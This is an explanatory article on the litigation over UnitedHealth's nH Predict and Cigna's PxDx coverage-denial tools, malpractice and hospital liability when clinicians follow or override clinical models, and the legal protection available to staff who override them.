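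Patients and their families filed *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They want to represent everyone whom UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans have denied benefits since November 2019 because of the nH Predict tool. They say that the company used the tool in place of physicians and that some of them had to pay up to $70,000 for continuing care, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

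The patients also allege that UnitedHealth made its employees follow the tool's predictions by threatening to fire them. The Star Tribune reports that the original complaint cited STAT's reporting for the claim that the company had disciplined and dismissed staff. The complaint therefore does not independently confirm what Ross and Herman reported.

The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. This figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also claims that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to a law firm's summary, AGG's *UnitedHealthcare must face state law claims in class action suit*. If patients appealed only 0.2% of denials, that would be far too few to give an error rate for the rest. The 0.2% also looks too low for these patients, because the health department's inspector general found that 18% of nursing-home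 admission denials were appealed.

### Why did the contract claims survive?

The patients brought seven claims under state law. UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss them all, arguing that the patients hadn't finished Medicare's appeals process and that federal law displaced the claims.

The appeals process has four levels. An independent review organisation considers the denial and, if asked, reconsiders it. The patient can then appeal to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the patients had completed all four levels, but in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let them sue anyway in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that approached the final stage. If so, patients had virtually no way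 to complete the process. Some had also gone without care and allegedly got worse or died, which a later payment couldn't remedy.

Displacement by federal law was a bigger obstacle. The judge asked whether each claim would regulate the same subject as Medicare's own standards:

| Claim | What the court would have to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract, and breach of the implied duty of good faith | Whether UnitedHealth did what its own plan documents promised | Survived |
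| Insurance bad faith | Whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable | Dismissed |
| Unjust enrichment | Which payments UnitedHealth owed the patients for care | Dismissed |
| Claims based on Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes | Whether UnitedHealth met state standards for evaluating claims | Dismissed |

The plan documents said that the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about members' care, and didn't mention AI. The judge could compare that promise with how the company actually made those decisions, without asking whether Medicare should have covered anyone's stay.

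Under this ruling, patients can't use state law to argue that relying on nH Predict was unreasonable, but they can argue that UnitedHealth promised to make decisions another way. An insurer could weaken similar claims by rewriting its plan documents to say that software helps its staff make decisions. It would still have to follow CMS's rules on individual assessment, but patients would find it harder to sue if it broke them.

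In June 2025 the judge refused UnitedHealth permission to seek reconsideration, but he confirmed that the remaining claims covered only breaches of the plan documents. The company then proposed splitting the exchange of evidence into two stages, starting with whether nH Predict had replaced medical directors in the named patients' cases. The court rejected that proposal, so the exchange could include evidence about the wider group of patients from the start.

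### Why do the staff records matter?

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's order of 9 March 2026 covers records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of medical directors as well as care coordinators. The records go back to November 2017, about 20 months before naviHealth began using nH Predict for UnitedHealthcare's members, so the patients' lawyers can check whether the company changed its incentives or disciplined staff differently once the tool was in use.

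UnitedHealth had offered only the criteria for judging medical directors, along with documents to show that it didn't pay them according to how many requests they denied. It cited an earlier case involving the railway company BNSF, in which a court found the claim that bad performance reviews had driven employees to misconduct too speculative. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to include the coordinators anyway.

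That matters because the dispute is about who made the decisions. If a physician signed each denial, UnitedHealth appears to have kept its promise. But if coordinators had to match a prediction, and directors lost pay or got warnings for approving too many extensions, the patients could argue that the software had effectively decided. UnitedHealth could reply that it promised members a clinician's decision and never promised that the clinician would have no performance goals. That reply is strong on a literal reading of the plan documents. It may be weaker against the good-faith claim, because a company can breach its duty of good faith by technically keeping a promise while depriving the other side of its benefit.

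The order requires the company to hand over evidence but doesn't decide what that evidence proves. Elkins left the question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions for later in the case.

She also refused several of the patients' other requests, as well as the one for every naviHealth employee's disciplinary records. UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the tool's source code, data and rules, the medical guidelines behind it, or figures on the whole group's revenue and profits. It also doesn't have to provide records on rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where it says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict.

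The patients' remaining claims don't depend on whether the predictions were accurate, so losing the source code and data does limited damage to their case. But without that material, the case probably won't reveal whether nH Predict learned from stays that insurers had cut short. The patients will get documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how much UnitedHealth expected to save in post-acute care by buying naviHealth.

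The company must also identify the medical directors and coordinators involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. Their names may be more useful than the personnel files, which generally don't record why someone lost their job. Former employees can describe what their managers told them, and lawyers for both sides can question them under oath.

### UnitedHealth's defence and the route to trial

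UnitedHealth's central defence is that its physicians made every denial by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict. It says coordinators use the tool to prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment, and to help choose the date of the next review. CMS allows these uses. If the evidence supports this account, the contract claims will probably fail, even if some denials were wrong.

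UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies that staff had to follow the tool under threat of termination. It also denies that the case is suitable for a class action. If the court agrees on that point, each patient might have to sue alone, which few could afford over a short nursing-home stay.

The two sides also disagree about what the patients could recover. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), one measure of their loss is how much they overpaid in premiums for a plan that didn't provide the promised review by clinicians. If that promise was worth $10 a month, a patient who had paid premiums for two years would have lost $240, far less than a $70,000 bill for care. But the patients' lawyers could use a similar calculation for the whole class, without proving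 what care each person should have received. As an alternative, they have proposed compensation for the breaches themselves.

UnitedHealth wants to defeat the premium theory with the filed-rate doctrine, which bars court challenges to prices that a regulator has approved. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS that help determine their premiums. The patients' lawyers objected that UnitedHealth had raised the defence too late. They also cited a case in which the doctrine didn't protect an insurer that hadn't disclosed the disputed practice to its regulator. Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defence on 1 September 2026, which allows the company to argue the point but doesn't decide it.

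The case has moved slowly. UnitedHealth had to produce the records by 30 March 2026, but got until 29 April because of the amount of data and the age of the records, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, then set this timetable:

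| Step | Deadline or target |
|---|---|
| Patients ask the court to certify a class | 31 December 2026 |
| Both sides finish gathering factual evidence | 11 March 2027 |
| Either side asks the court to decide the case without a trial | 29 July 2027 |
| Case ready for trial | About 6 December 2027 |

These dates may be postponed. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for the September hearing gave the patients' experts another month, until 14 October, and required both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgement.

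### How do the Humana and Cigna cases differ?

Patients made much the same allegations against Humana, which also used naviHealth and nH Predict, in a proposed class action filed in Kentucky in December 2023. Humana has said that it keeps a human in the loop whenever it uses AI, and that it bases coverage decisions on patients' needs, clinicians' judgement and Medicare's guidelines.

Humana was a customer of naviHealth, which belongs to UnitedHealth, Humana's largest competitor. Where naviHealth's staff managed the stays, Humana could say that it didn't set their performance goals, so its patients might need records from naviHealth. But Humana remains responsible to Medicare for work it gives to contractors, so it can't avoid CMS's rules by saying that naviHealth did the work.

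The Cigna case is about physicians who allegedly signed denials without reading the files. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a Cigna system that compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that the company would accept for it. If they didn't match, the system put the claim in a batch for a medical director to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

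Total review time = 300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours

A former Cigna doctor told reporters that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their argument resembles the one against UnitedHealth, because their plans gave a medical director the job of deciding whether care was medically necessary.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that it used the system to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests and procedures. It said that nobody went without care because the check came after treatment, and that it couldn't confirm that PxDx had affected the people who sued.

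Part of this reply is reasonable. If a doctor spent five minutes on each of those 300,000 claims, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about two months for 75 full-time doctors. That would be wasteful if Cigna had good evidence that the tests were almost never useful for the diagnoses listed. But a diagnosis code may leave out the reason a doctor ordered a test, and a patient can still get the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI also wouldn't matter under California's SB 1120, because that law covers algorithms and other software tools.

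The reported review times suggest that an insurer can get its doctors to follow software without setting an adherence target, by giving them so many cases that they have no time to disagree. In 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said the company had tracked how quickly she worked and threatened to fire her for being too slow. Cigna said it expected its medical directors to review cases thoroughly and independently. None of the five state laws in the table sets a minimum review time, so a patient who wants to prove that a doctor didn't read her file will probably need the insurer's own logs.

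## Who is liable when a clinician follows or rejects a model?

A patient who sues over harmful treatment usually has to prove negligence. Under US law, a clinician is safest if she gives the care that competent colleagues would give, whatever the model recommends. But potential jurors tend to favour clinicians who followed the model, and they are harsher on a radiologist who missed something software had flagged. A hospital generally has to pay for its employees' negligence. A policy that discouraged staff from overriding the model could also count against the hospital, though that is a prediction rather than settled law.

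### What does a patient have to prove?

The patient has to show that the clinician owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused an injury and that he suffered a loss as a result. He must show that each is more likely than not. The duty is rarely in doubt once she is treating him. She breaches it if she falls below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent clinician in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances.

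Expert witnesses tell the court what competent clinicians do. They may describe more than one acceptable approach, and in many states a physician can defend herself by showing that a "respectable minority" of physicians would have done the same.

A clinician isn't negligent merely for following or overriding a model. If a nurse examines a patient after a sepsis alert, finds him well and dismisses the alert, she may have met the standard of care even if he turns out to have sepsis. If she dismisses it without looking at him, she probably hasn't. A low score wouldn't excuse her failure to call a doctor if the patient was visibly getting worse and a competent nurse would have called one.

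A claim can also fail on causation. Suppose prompt antibiotics would have raised a patient's chance of survival from 60% to 80%. Out of 100 such patients, 40 die without prompt treatment and 20 die with it:

Share of deaths due to the delay = (40 − 20) / 40 = 50%

That falls just short of "more likely than not", so a family might lose even if the nurse was plainly careless. If prompt treatment would have raised the chance of survival to 85%, the share would be 62.5% and the family could win. Some states also allow compensation for a lost chance of survival.

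### The four cases

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, applied these principles to a physician who gets advice from a model. Harm arises in two of the four cases, and whether she is liable depends mainly on whether the care she gave was standard:

| | The model was right | The model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | No harm, so no liability | Harm. Probably liable if the advice was non-standard, probably not if it was standard |
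| **She rejects it** | Harm. Probably liable if she departed from standard care, probably not if she kept to it | No harm, so no liability |

Suppose the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug is 900 mg every three weeks, and a model recommends 4,500 mg for one patient. If the physician gives the higher dose and it harms the patient, she is probably liable, because her colleagues would have given 900 mg. If she gives 900 mg, the patient probably can't win a claim against her, even if the higher dose would have worked better.

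Price and colleagues concluded that medical AI carries the least liability risk when used as a "confirmatory tool", according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. The drawback is that a model can improve on standard care only by recommending something different, and the law gives physicians a reason to ignore those recommendations.

The standard of care may change as more physicians use these models. If most oncologists came to rely on a dosing model, a physician who followed it could say that she had done what her colleagues would do. One who rejected it might risk liability, though the respectable-minority rule would probably protect her for some time. Any change would probably come faster for some tools than for others, depending on regulatory approval, professional guidelines and physicians' practice.

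Much of this is still prediction. By mid-2024 no US court had directly decided how a model's advice affects the standard of care. In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the National Health Service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The article advised clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than the fact that the system made it. A note written at the time would help a clinician show that she had used her judgement.

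### How do potential jurors judge the physician?

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the chemotherapy example on a representative sample of US adults. The study recruited about 2,000 people in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356, excluding the rest mainly because they failed comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of the story, in which the model recommended either the standard or the non-standard dose and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

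Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants and extended it to Germany. A higher rating means that the decision seemed more reasonable, so the physician was less likely to be liable:

| Model's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
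|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Participants analysed | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

In 2020, participants rated a physician who accepted the model's non-standard dose slightly higher than one who rejected it. In the later samples the difference was too small to matter. US participants seem to have given physicians some credit both for keeping to standard care and for following the model. If they had cared only about standard care, they would have rated the physician who accepted the dose well below the one who rejected it.

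In every group, the physician who rejected the model's advice to give standard care fared worst. Among US adults, the gap between accepting and rejecting that advice was 1.9 points in 2020 and 0.7 points in 2023. Attitudes may have changed, but the two experiments also used different samples and slightly different questions.

The German physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians rated a colleague who accepted the non-standard dose as highly as one who accepted the standard dose. This suggests that sympathy for following a model isn't just a layperson's mistake. However, the physicians all came from four academic hospitals, and the researchers recruited fewer of them than they wanted.

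These ratings are not equivalent to verdicts. Real jurors hear competing experts, get instructions from a judge and discuss the case. Most claims settle before trial, and if the physician clearly gave standard care, a judge may rule for her without asking a jury. In this design, the model was also right whenever the physician rejected it, so some participants may have blamed her in hindsight for ignoring good advice.

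The ratings also assume that harm has already happened. A physician deciding what to do has to consider how likely it is:

Risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of liability if there is harm

Suppose she thinks a model's standard recommendation has a 30% chance of harming an unusually frail patient, compared with 10% for a lower dose. Suppose also that a jury would find against her 40% of the time if she had accepted the recommendation, and 60% of the time if she had rejected it:

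Risk if she accepts = 30% × 40% = 12%

Risk if she rejects = 10% × 60% = 6%

Jurors' preference for following a model gives a clinician a reason to follow it in close cases, but she is still safer rejecting its advice when she has good evidence that it is wrong.

### What if a radiologist misses something that AI flagged?

Every version of Tobia and colleagues' story included a model, so they couldn't show whether using one makes a clinician more or less likely to lose a case. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this with US adults, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In their study, 652 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed lung cancer. The researchers varied what participants learned about AI, then asked whether the radiologist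 had met her duty of care.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

| What participants learned about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use it | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
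| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, but half of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version, but participants judged her more harshly if AI had found it. If AI had also missed it, their judgments didn't differ significantly from when she hadn't used AI.

Telling participants about the AI's errors helped the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case. That seems fair if she had examined the scan carefully, because a flag is weaker evidence against her when half of all flags are false alarms. But half of the flagged scans are also abnormal, which is a good reason to look again before giving a stroke patient a drug that makes bleeding worse. A doctor who dismissed an ordinary medication alert might have a better argument, since about 93% of the 382 such alerts in the earlier study were irrelevant. She could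 cite such a figure only if someone had measured it, so a hospital that checks its alerts' accuracy may also help its staff defend themselves.

These results don't imply that radiologists are worse off with AI overall, because it may prevent many mistakes in the first place. Take 100 brain bleeds that radiologists would miss without AI. Suppose AI flags 80 of them, and the radiologists accept 60 of the flags and dismiss 20. If every patient with a missed bleed sued and jurors decided as in the experiment:

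Cases lost without AI = 100 × 56.3% = 56

Cases lost with AI = (20 × 72.9%) + (20 × 50%) = 25

Each dismissed flag is riskier than an ordinary mistake, but the radiologists lose fewer than half as many cases. The benefit would be smaller if the tool were less accurate or the radiologists ignored most of its flags.

The order in which a radiologist works can also affect how jurors see her. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment from March 2026 in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had flagged. In one version she looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other she interpreted it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gives the exact counts:

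Sided with the patient after one reading = 106 / 142 = 74.7%

Sided with the patient after two readings = 74 / 140 = 52.9%

The researchers didn't test why. Jurors may have thought that two readings showed more care, or that a first reading without AI showed independent judgement. Either way, a hospital that wants radiologists to feel free to disagree with AI could have them record an opinion before they see its result. This takes time, so it would be hard to combine with a strict target for scans per hour.

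A radiologist can also protect herself by agreeing with the AI and ordering another test. Baird told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing and being wrong discourage radiologists from disagreeing, and that patients then go through extra scans and anxiety. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists (32%) were concerned about their legal position when they overrode AI. McLaughlin and Spiess modelled this fear of being wrong on one's own, so an employer that adds a penalty for overrides should expect a larger effect than the penalty alone would have.

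### When is the hospital responsible?

The clearest basis for holding a hospital liable is that employers are liable for negligence their employees commit in the course of their work. If a nurse negligently follows a wrong sepsis score, the hospital generally has to compensate the patient, even if the hospital itself was not careless. Most US hospital nurses are employees, but many physicians are independent contractors. A patient may still be able to sue the hospital over a contractor's negligence if the hospital presented the physician as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that.

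A hospital can also be liable for its own carelessness. Courts have held that hospitals must take reasonable care to check that physicians are competent before letting them practise, and to review them periodically. A patient could argue that a hospital should take similar care with a model by checking how it was validated, how well it works on local patients and whether it gets worse over time. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court suggested that a hospital might have a duty to investigate a product's safety. It didn't settle how far that duty would go, partly because repeating the work of federal regulators might cost a lot and add little.

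| Argument against the hospital | Have courts accepted it? |
|---|---|
| An employee was negligent | Yes, as a general rule that applies with or without AI |
| The hospital chose or kept an incompetent physician | Yes, in many states |
| The hospital chose or kept a bad model | A prediction based on the rule for physicians |
| The hospital should have supervised each treatment decision | Rarely, and probably not for each output of a model |
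| The hospital discouraged staff from overriding a model | A prediction with no established precedent |

The last argument matters most for penalties. Suppose a hospital rates nurses on how often they follow a sepsis model. A nurse thinks a patient with a low score is seriously ill, but she doesn't call a doctor because she has already had two warnings for overriding it. The patient could argue that the hospital was negligent in adopting the policy, since it could foresee that warnings would stop some justified overrides. Useful evidence would include the warnings, staff complaints, or figures showing that the model missed many cases.

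The hospital could reasonably defend itself by showing that overrides had been harming patients and that it warned only nurses whose overrides were unjustified. The patient would also have to prove that the nurse would have acted differently without the policy. *Zilisch*, the Arizona case about State Farm's payment goals, is a loose parallel, but it concerned an insurer's duties to its policyholder, so it wouldn't bind a court in a malpractice case.

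A plaintiff may not need this second argument if an employed nurse was negligent, because the hospital is liable for her negligence anyway. The policy matters more if the clinician was a contractor, or if a jury thinks she acted reasonably under the pressure she faced.

In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems. They argue that a model may work much better in one place than another, so hospitals need an incentive to monitor and adapt it. If a developer withheld the information needed to do this, liability would move to the developer. The proposal isn't current law, but it would give hospitals a stronger financial reason to listen to staff who think the model is wrong.

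Contracts and insurance can also change who pays. Digital Diagnostics, which makes software that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for it and accepts liability for injuries the software causes. A hospital whose supplier accepts no liability might have to pay for the same kind of mistake itself.

### Can others blame the clinician for not overriding?

A developer or hospital may admit that a model was wrong but argue that a clinician should have caught the error. The defendant isn't liable for the harm if the court treats the clinician's failure as a superseding cause, meaning a later act that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm.

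Suppose a developer carelessly releases a sepsis model that gives low risk scores to patients on a common heart drug. A nurse can see that one of these patients is very ill, but she relies on the low score and he dies. The developer could argue that the model was only advisory, that staff were instructed to use their own judgement, and that the nurse's decision caused the death.

Courts usually accept this kind of argument only if the later act was hard to foresee. It is quite easy to foresee that a nurse will trust a score too much, since automation bias is well known. The developer would have a better case if the nurse had ignored an explicit warning not to use the model for patients on that drug, or if something extraordinary had happened, such as a clinician deliberately harming the patient.

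A hospital that penalises overrides would find the argument harder to make, because it created the pressure not to override and can hardly call the result unforeseeable. Even if the argument succeeded, the hospital would normally still be liable for its employee's negligence. The developer, by contrast, may not know about the hospital's policy. It could argue that the penalties, together with the nurse's mistake, broke the causal link between its model and the death.

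Courts often don't have to choose between blaming one party completely and letting it off. They can let a jury divide responsibility according to comparative fault. Suppose the patient's family wins $1 million, and the jury assigns 40% of the fault to the developer, 35% to the hospital and 25% to the nurse:

Developer's share = 40% × $1,000,000 = $400,000

Hospital's share, including its nurse = (35% + 25%) × $1,000,000 = $600,000

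If the nurse's mistake were instead a superseding cause, the developer would pay nothing. This simple division leaves out state rules that sometimes make one defendant pay another's share.

Developers have other defences. Product liability can make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness, but courts have mostly been reluctant to apply it to healthcare software, partly because they have seen the software as advice to a physician who makes the final decision. Federal law also blocks many state claims against devices that went through the strictest form of approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but most AI devices reached the market by an easier route that generally gives less protection.

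California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A hospital that used a model therefore can't escape liability with that argument.

According to *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the bill that created the section, nobody had yet used that defence successfully. Air Canada had tried a similar defence in a Canadian tribunal after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger C$812.02 in damages and fees. Technology companies and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system. The final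 text allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

Under those exceptions, a developer can still argue that the nurse should have overridden the model, though it can't argue that the model acted alone. The vetoed AB 2575 would have barred one version of that defence, that her failure to override was a superseding cause. The current law might encourage defendants to look for a human to blame, although a court could still find that the clinician's mistake was foreseeable.

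### What does federal anti-discrimination law require?

Hospitals also have a duty to prevent discrimination through the models they use. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most US hospitals and many insurers. In May 2024 the US health department issued a rule that applies this prohibition to the use of "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI and paper scoring charts.

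Since May 2025 the rule has required these organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider rule's protections for gender identity, but left these duties in place for the other characteristics. An agency can rewrite a rule like this, as the CFPB did with Regulation B, so the duties may change.

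The rule targets tools such as one that estimated whether a woman who had given birth by caesarean could safely have a vaginal birth next time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2017 study which found that the tool gave Black and Latina women lower chances of success than similar white women, and that doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result. A hospital using such a tool might replace it, remove race from the calculation, or tell staff when not to rely on the score.

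Other biased tools are harder to identify. The committee also describes software from Optum, another UnitedHealth company, that underestimated the needs of Black patients. It predicted the cost of patients' care rather than how ill they were, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions. The software didn't use race as an input, so the duty to look for tools with such inputs wouldn't necessarily cover it, though the general ban on discrimination could still apply.

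The rule doesn't expressly protect an employee who overrides a tool. But a hospital that knows a score underestimates some patients' needs, and still disciplines a nurse for giving them more care than the score indicates, will have trouble showing that it made reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. A cluster of overrides for one group of patients would also be a good reason to test the tool for such problems. The hospital would also need to check who benefits from overrides, as lenders do.

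## Can an employer punish staff for overriding a model?

In the US, an employer can often punish an employee for overriding a model, because most employees have no contract that limits the reasons for dismissing them. An employee is better protected if she has a union contract, or if her override involves something the law already protects, such as reporting a danger to patients. A bill in Congress would protect the override itself in health care. California's legislature passed a narrower bill in August 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

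### Alerts that nurses felt they had to follow

In 2023 Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal about a sepsis alert that she thought was wrong. Her patient had leukaemia, which, like an infection, can raise the white blood cell count. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew blood for testing, and the patient didn't have sepsis.

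Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, told the Associated Press in 2025 about a more dangerous alert. The software flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluids. Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis and that the fluid might be too much for the patient's kidneys. A supervising nurse told Hart to follow the protocol anyway, and the plan changed only when a doctor stepped in.

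Beebe's hospital had a reasonable case for its rule. If missing sepsis is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, a nurse should do the test whenever she thinks there is more than about a 2% chance of sepsis. Large doses of fluid can seriously harm a dialysis patient, so Hart needed much more freedom to disagree. A hospital ignores this difference if it threatens the same punishment for every departure from a sepsis protocol.

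Neither nurse reported being punished for an override. Their accounts are evidence of pressure to comply, but they don't show how often hospitals carry out such threats. Beebe was also a representative of the California Nurses Association, which campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals.

Much of the other evidence comes from unions. National Nurses United, the association's national affiliate, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. About half said their employer used an algorithm to work out how much care each patient needed, which can affect how many nurses a ward gets. Of these, 69% said the result differed from their own assessment. Where hospitals used scores to predict how patients would do, about 40% of nurses said they couldn't change a score to reflect their judgement. The union didn't pick these nurses at random, and those with complaints were probably more likely to answer.

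*A.B. 2575* (2026), a California Nurses Association fact sheet for the vetoed state bill, lists staffing systems among hospitals' uses of AI. Disagreeing with a staffing score is different from disagreeing with an alert, because a nurse who decides that her patient is sicker than the score suggests can't call in another nurse by herself. Her only options may be to complain or to refuse the assignment.

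Hospitals reject the idea that software makes the decisions. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition that included physicians' groups and health plans, states that clinicians "retain full oversight and responsibility". Beebe's account is compatible with this. She was responsible for her patient and could override the alert, but she expected to bear the consequences alone if she did and was wrong.

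### What protects a nurse or doctor today?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect an employee who reports a problem. California's Health and Safety Code bars a health facility from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. If the facility punishes them within 120 days of a complaint it knew about, the law presumes retaliation unless the facility rebuts the presumption.

Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert and gets a disciplinary warning the next day. Dismissing an alert isn't itself a complaint, so this law may not help her. She would have a much better case if she had reported a week earlier that the software kept wrongly flagging leukaemia patients. A nurse who expects to override a tool often would be wise to put her concerns about it in writing first.

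New York's law for health workers goes a little further, because it also protects an employee who refuses to take part in a practice that she reasonably and in good faith believes is improper care. Improper care here means a breach of a legal rule that involves a significant danger to the public or to a particular patient, so the law would fit Hart's objection to the fluids better than Beebe's objection to a blood test.

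An employee may also be able to sue if her dismissal conflicts with a clear public policy. Two older cases suggest how courts might apply this rule to staff who override software. In *Kirk v. Mercy Hospital Tri-County* (1993), a Missouri nurse believed that a patient had toxic shock syndrome and needed antibiotics, which the doctor hadn't ordered. She told her superior, who told her to stay out of it. The patient died, and the hospital later dismissed the nurse. An appeals court let her sue because the state's nursing law set out a clear policy that nurses should look after their patients properly.

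In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor objected to developing a liquid medicine that contained a large amount of saccharin, which some researchers then suspected of causing cancer. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a dismissal could violate public policy, and that a professional code of ethics might sometimes be the source of that policy. But it ruled against Pierce, seeing her dispute with the company as a difference of medical opinion and noting that the company couldn't test the drug on people until the FDA had reviewed it.

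Many overrides will look more like Pierce's case than Kirk's. If a nurse thinks a patient is fine and a well-tested model rates him as high-risk, her employer can call this a difference of opinion. Her case would be stronger if she could point to a specific professional duty. California's nursing regulations, for example, require a registered nurse to assess her patients directly and to act as their advocate by challenging decisions against their interests. A hospital that punished her for making such an assessment would find it harder to call the dispute a difference of opinion.

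A union contract usually gives a nurse broader protection, because it typically allows discipline only for "just cause" and she doesn't have to prove retaliation. The union can take a dispute to an arbitrator, who may ask whether the nurse knew the rule, whether the rule was reasonable, whether the hospital investigated fairly and whether it treated other nurses the same way.

However, an employee who thinks an instruction is wrong generally has to follow it and challenge it afterwards, unless following it would be unsafe or illegal. Arbitrators often call this "obey now, grieve later". Beebe would probably have had to draw the blood. Hart could have argued that the fluids were unsafe, but he would have risked the arbitrator disagreeing.

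Unions have begun to bargain over AI. New York nurses who went on strike at several large hospital systems in January 2026 won contracts with safeguards on AI, according to their union. A nurse facing a disciplinary warning for overriding an alert would get little help from a promise to consult nurses before introducing a tool, and more from a clause that barred discipline for overrides made in good faith after examining the patient.

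### Why do bank and insurance staff have less protection?

No licence requires a loan underwriter to use independent judgement about borrowers, so it is harder for her to argue that public policy protects an override. Her best protection is the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010. It bars most consumer lenders from retaliating against an employee who objects to, or refuses to take part in, something she reasonably believes breaks consumer finance law, including the ban on discrimination in lending.

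The bank can't lawfully punish the underwriter if she overrides a score because she has good reason to think the bank applies it more strictly to Black applicants, but this law doesn't protect her if she overrides it because she thinks the applicant will repay. The July 2026 change to Regulation B has probably narrowed her protection. She could once have cited the regulation to support an objection that a neutral score had a disparate impact. The regulation now contradicts that objection, so a bank could argue that her belief was unreasonable.

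This seems a sensible place to draw the line in lending. A bank that couldn't discipline underwriters for bad low-side overrides would struggle to control its losses, and regulators would rightly object.

The 2010 Act generally doesn't cover the business of insurance. The federal rule against rewarding staff for supporting denials gives a medical director at a private health plan some protection, but it applies less clearly to a care coordinator. If she works on Medicare Advantage, she might turn to the False Claims Act, which protects employees who try to stop fraud against the government. But she would have to connect her objection to money that the insurer obtained or kept by deception, which is difficult when her complaint is that the insurer paid for too little care.

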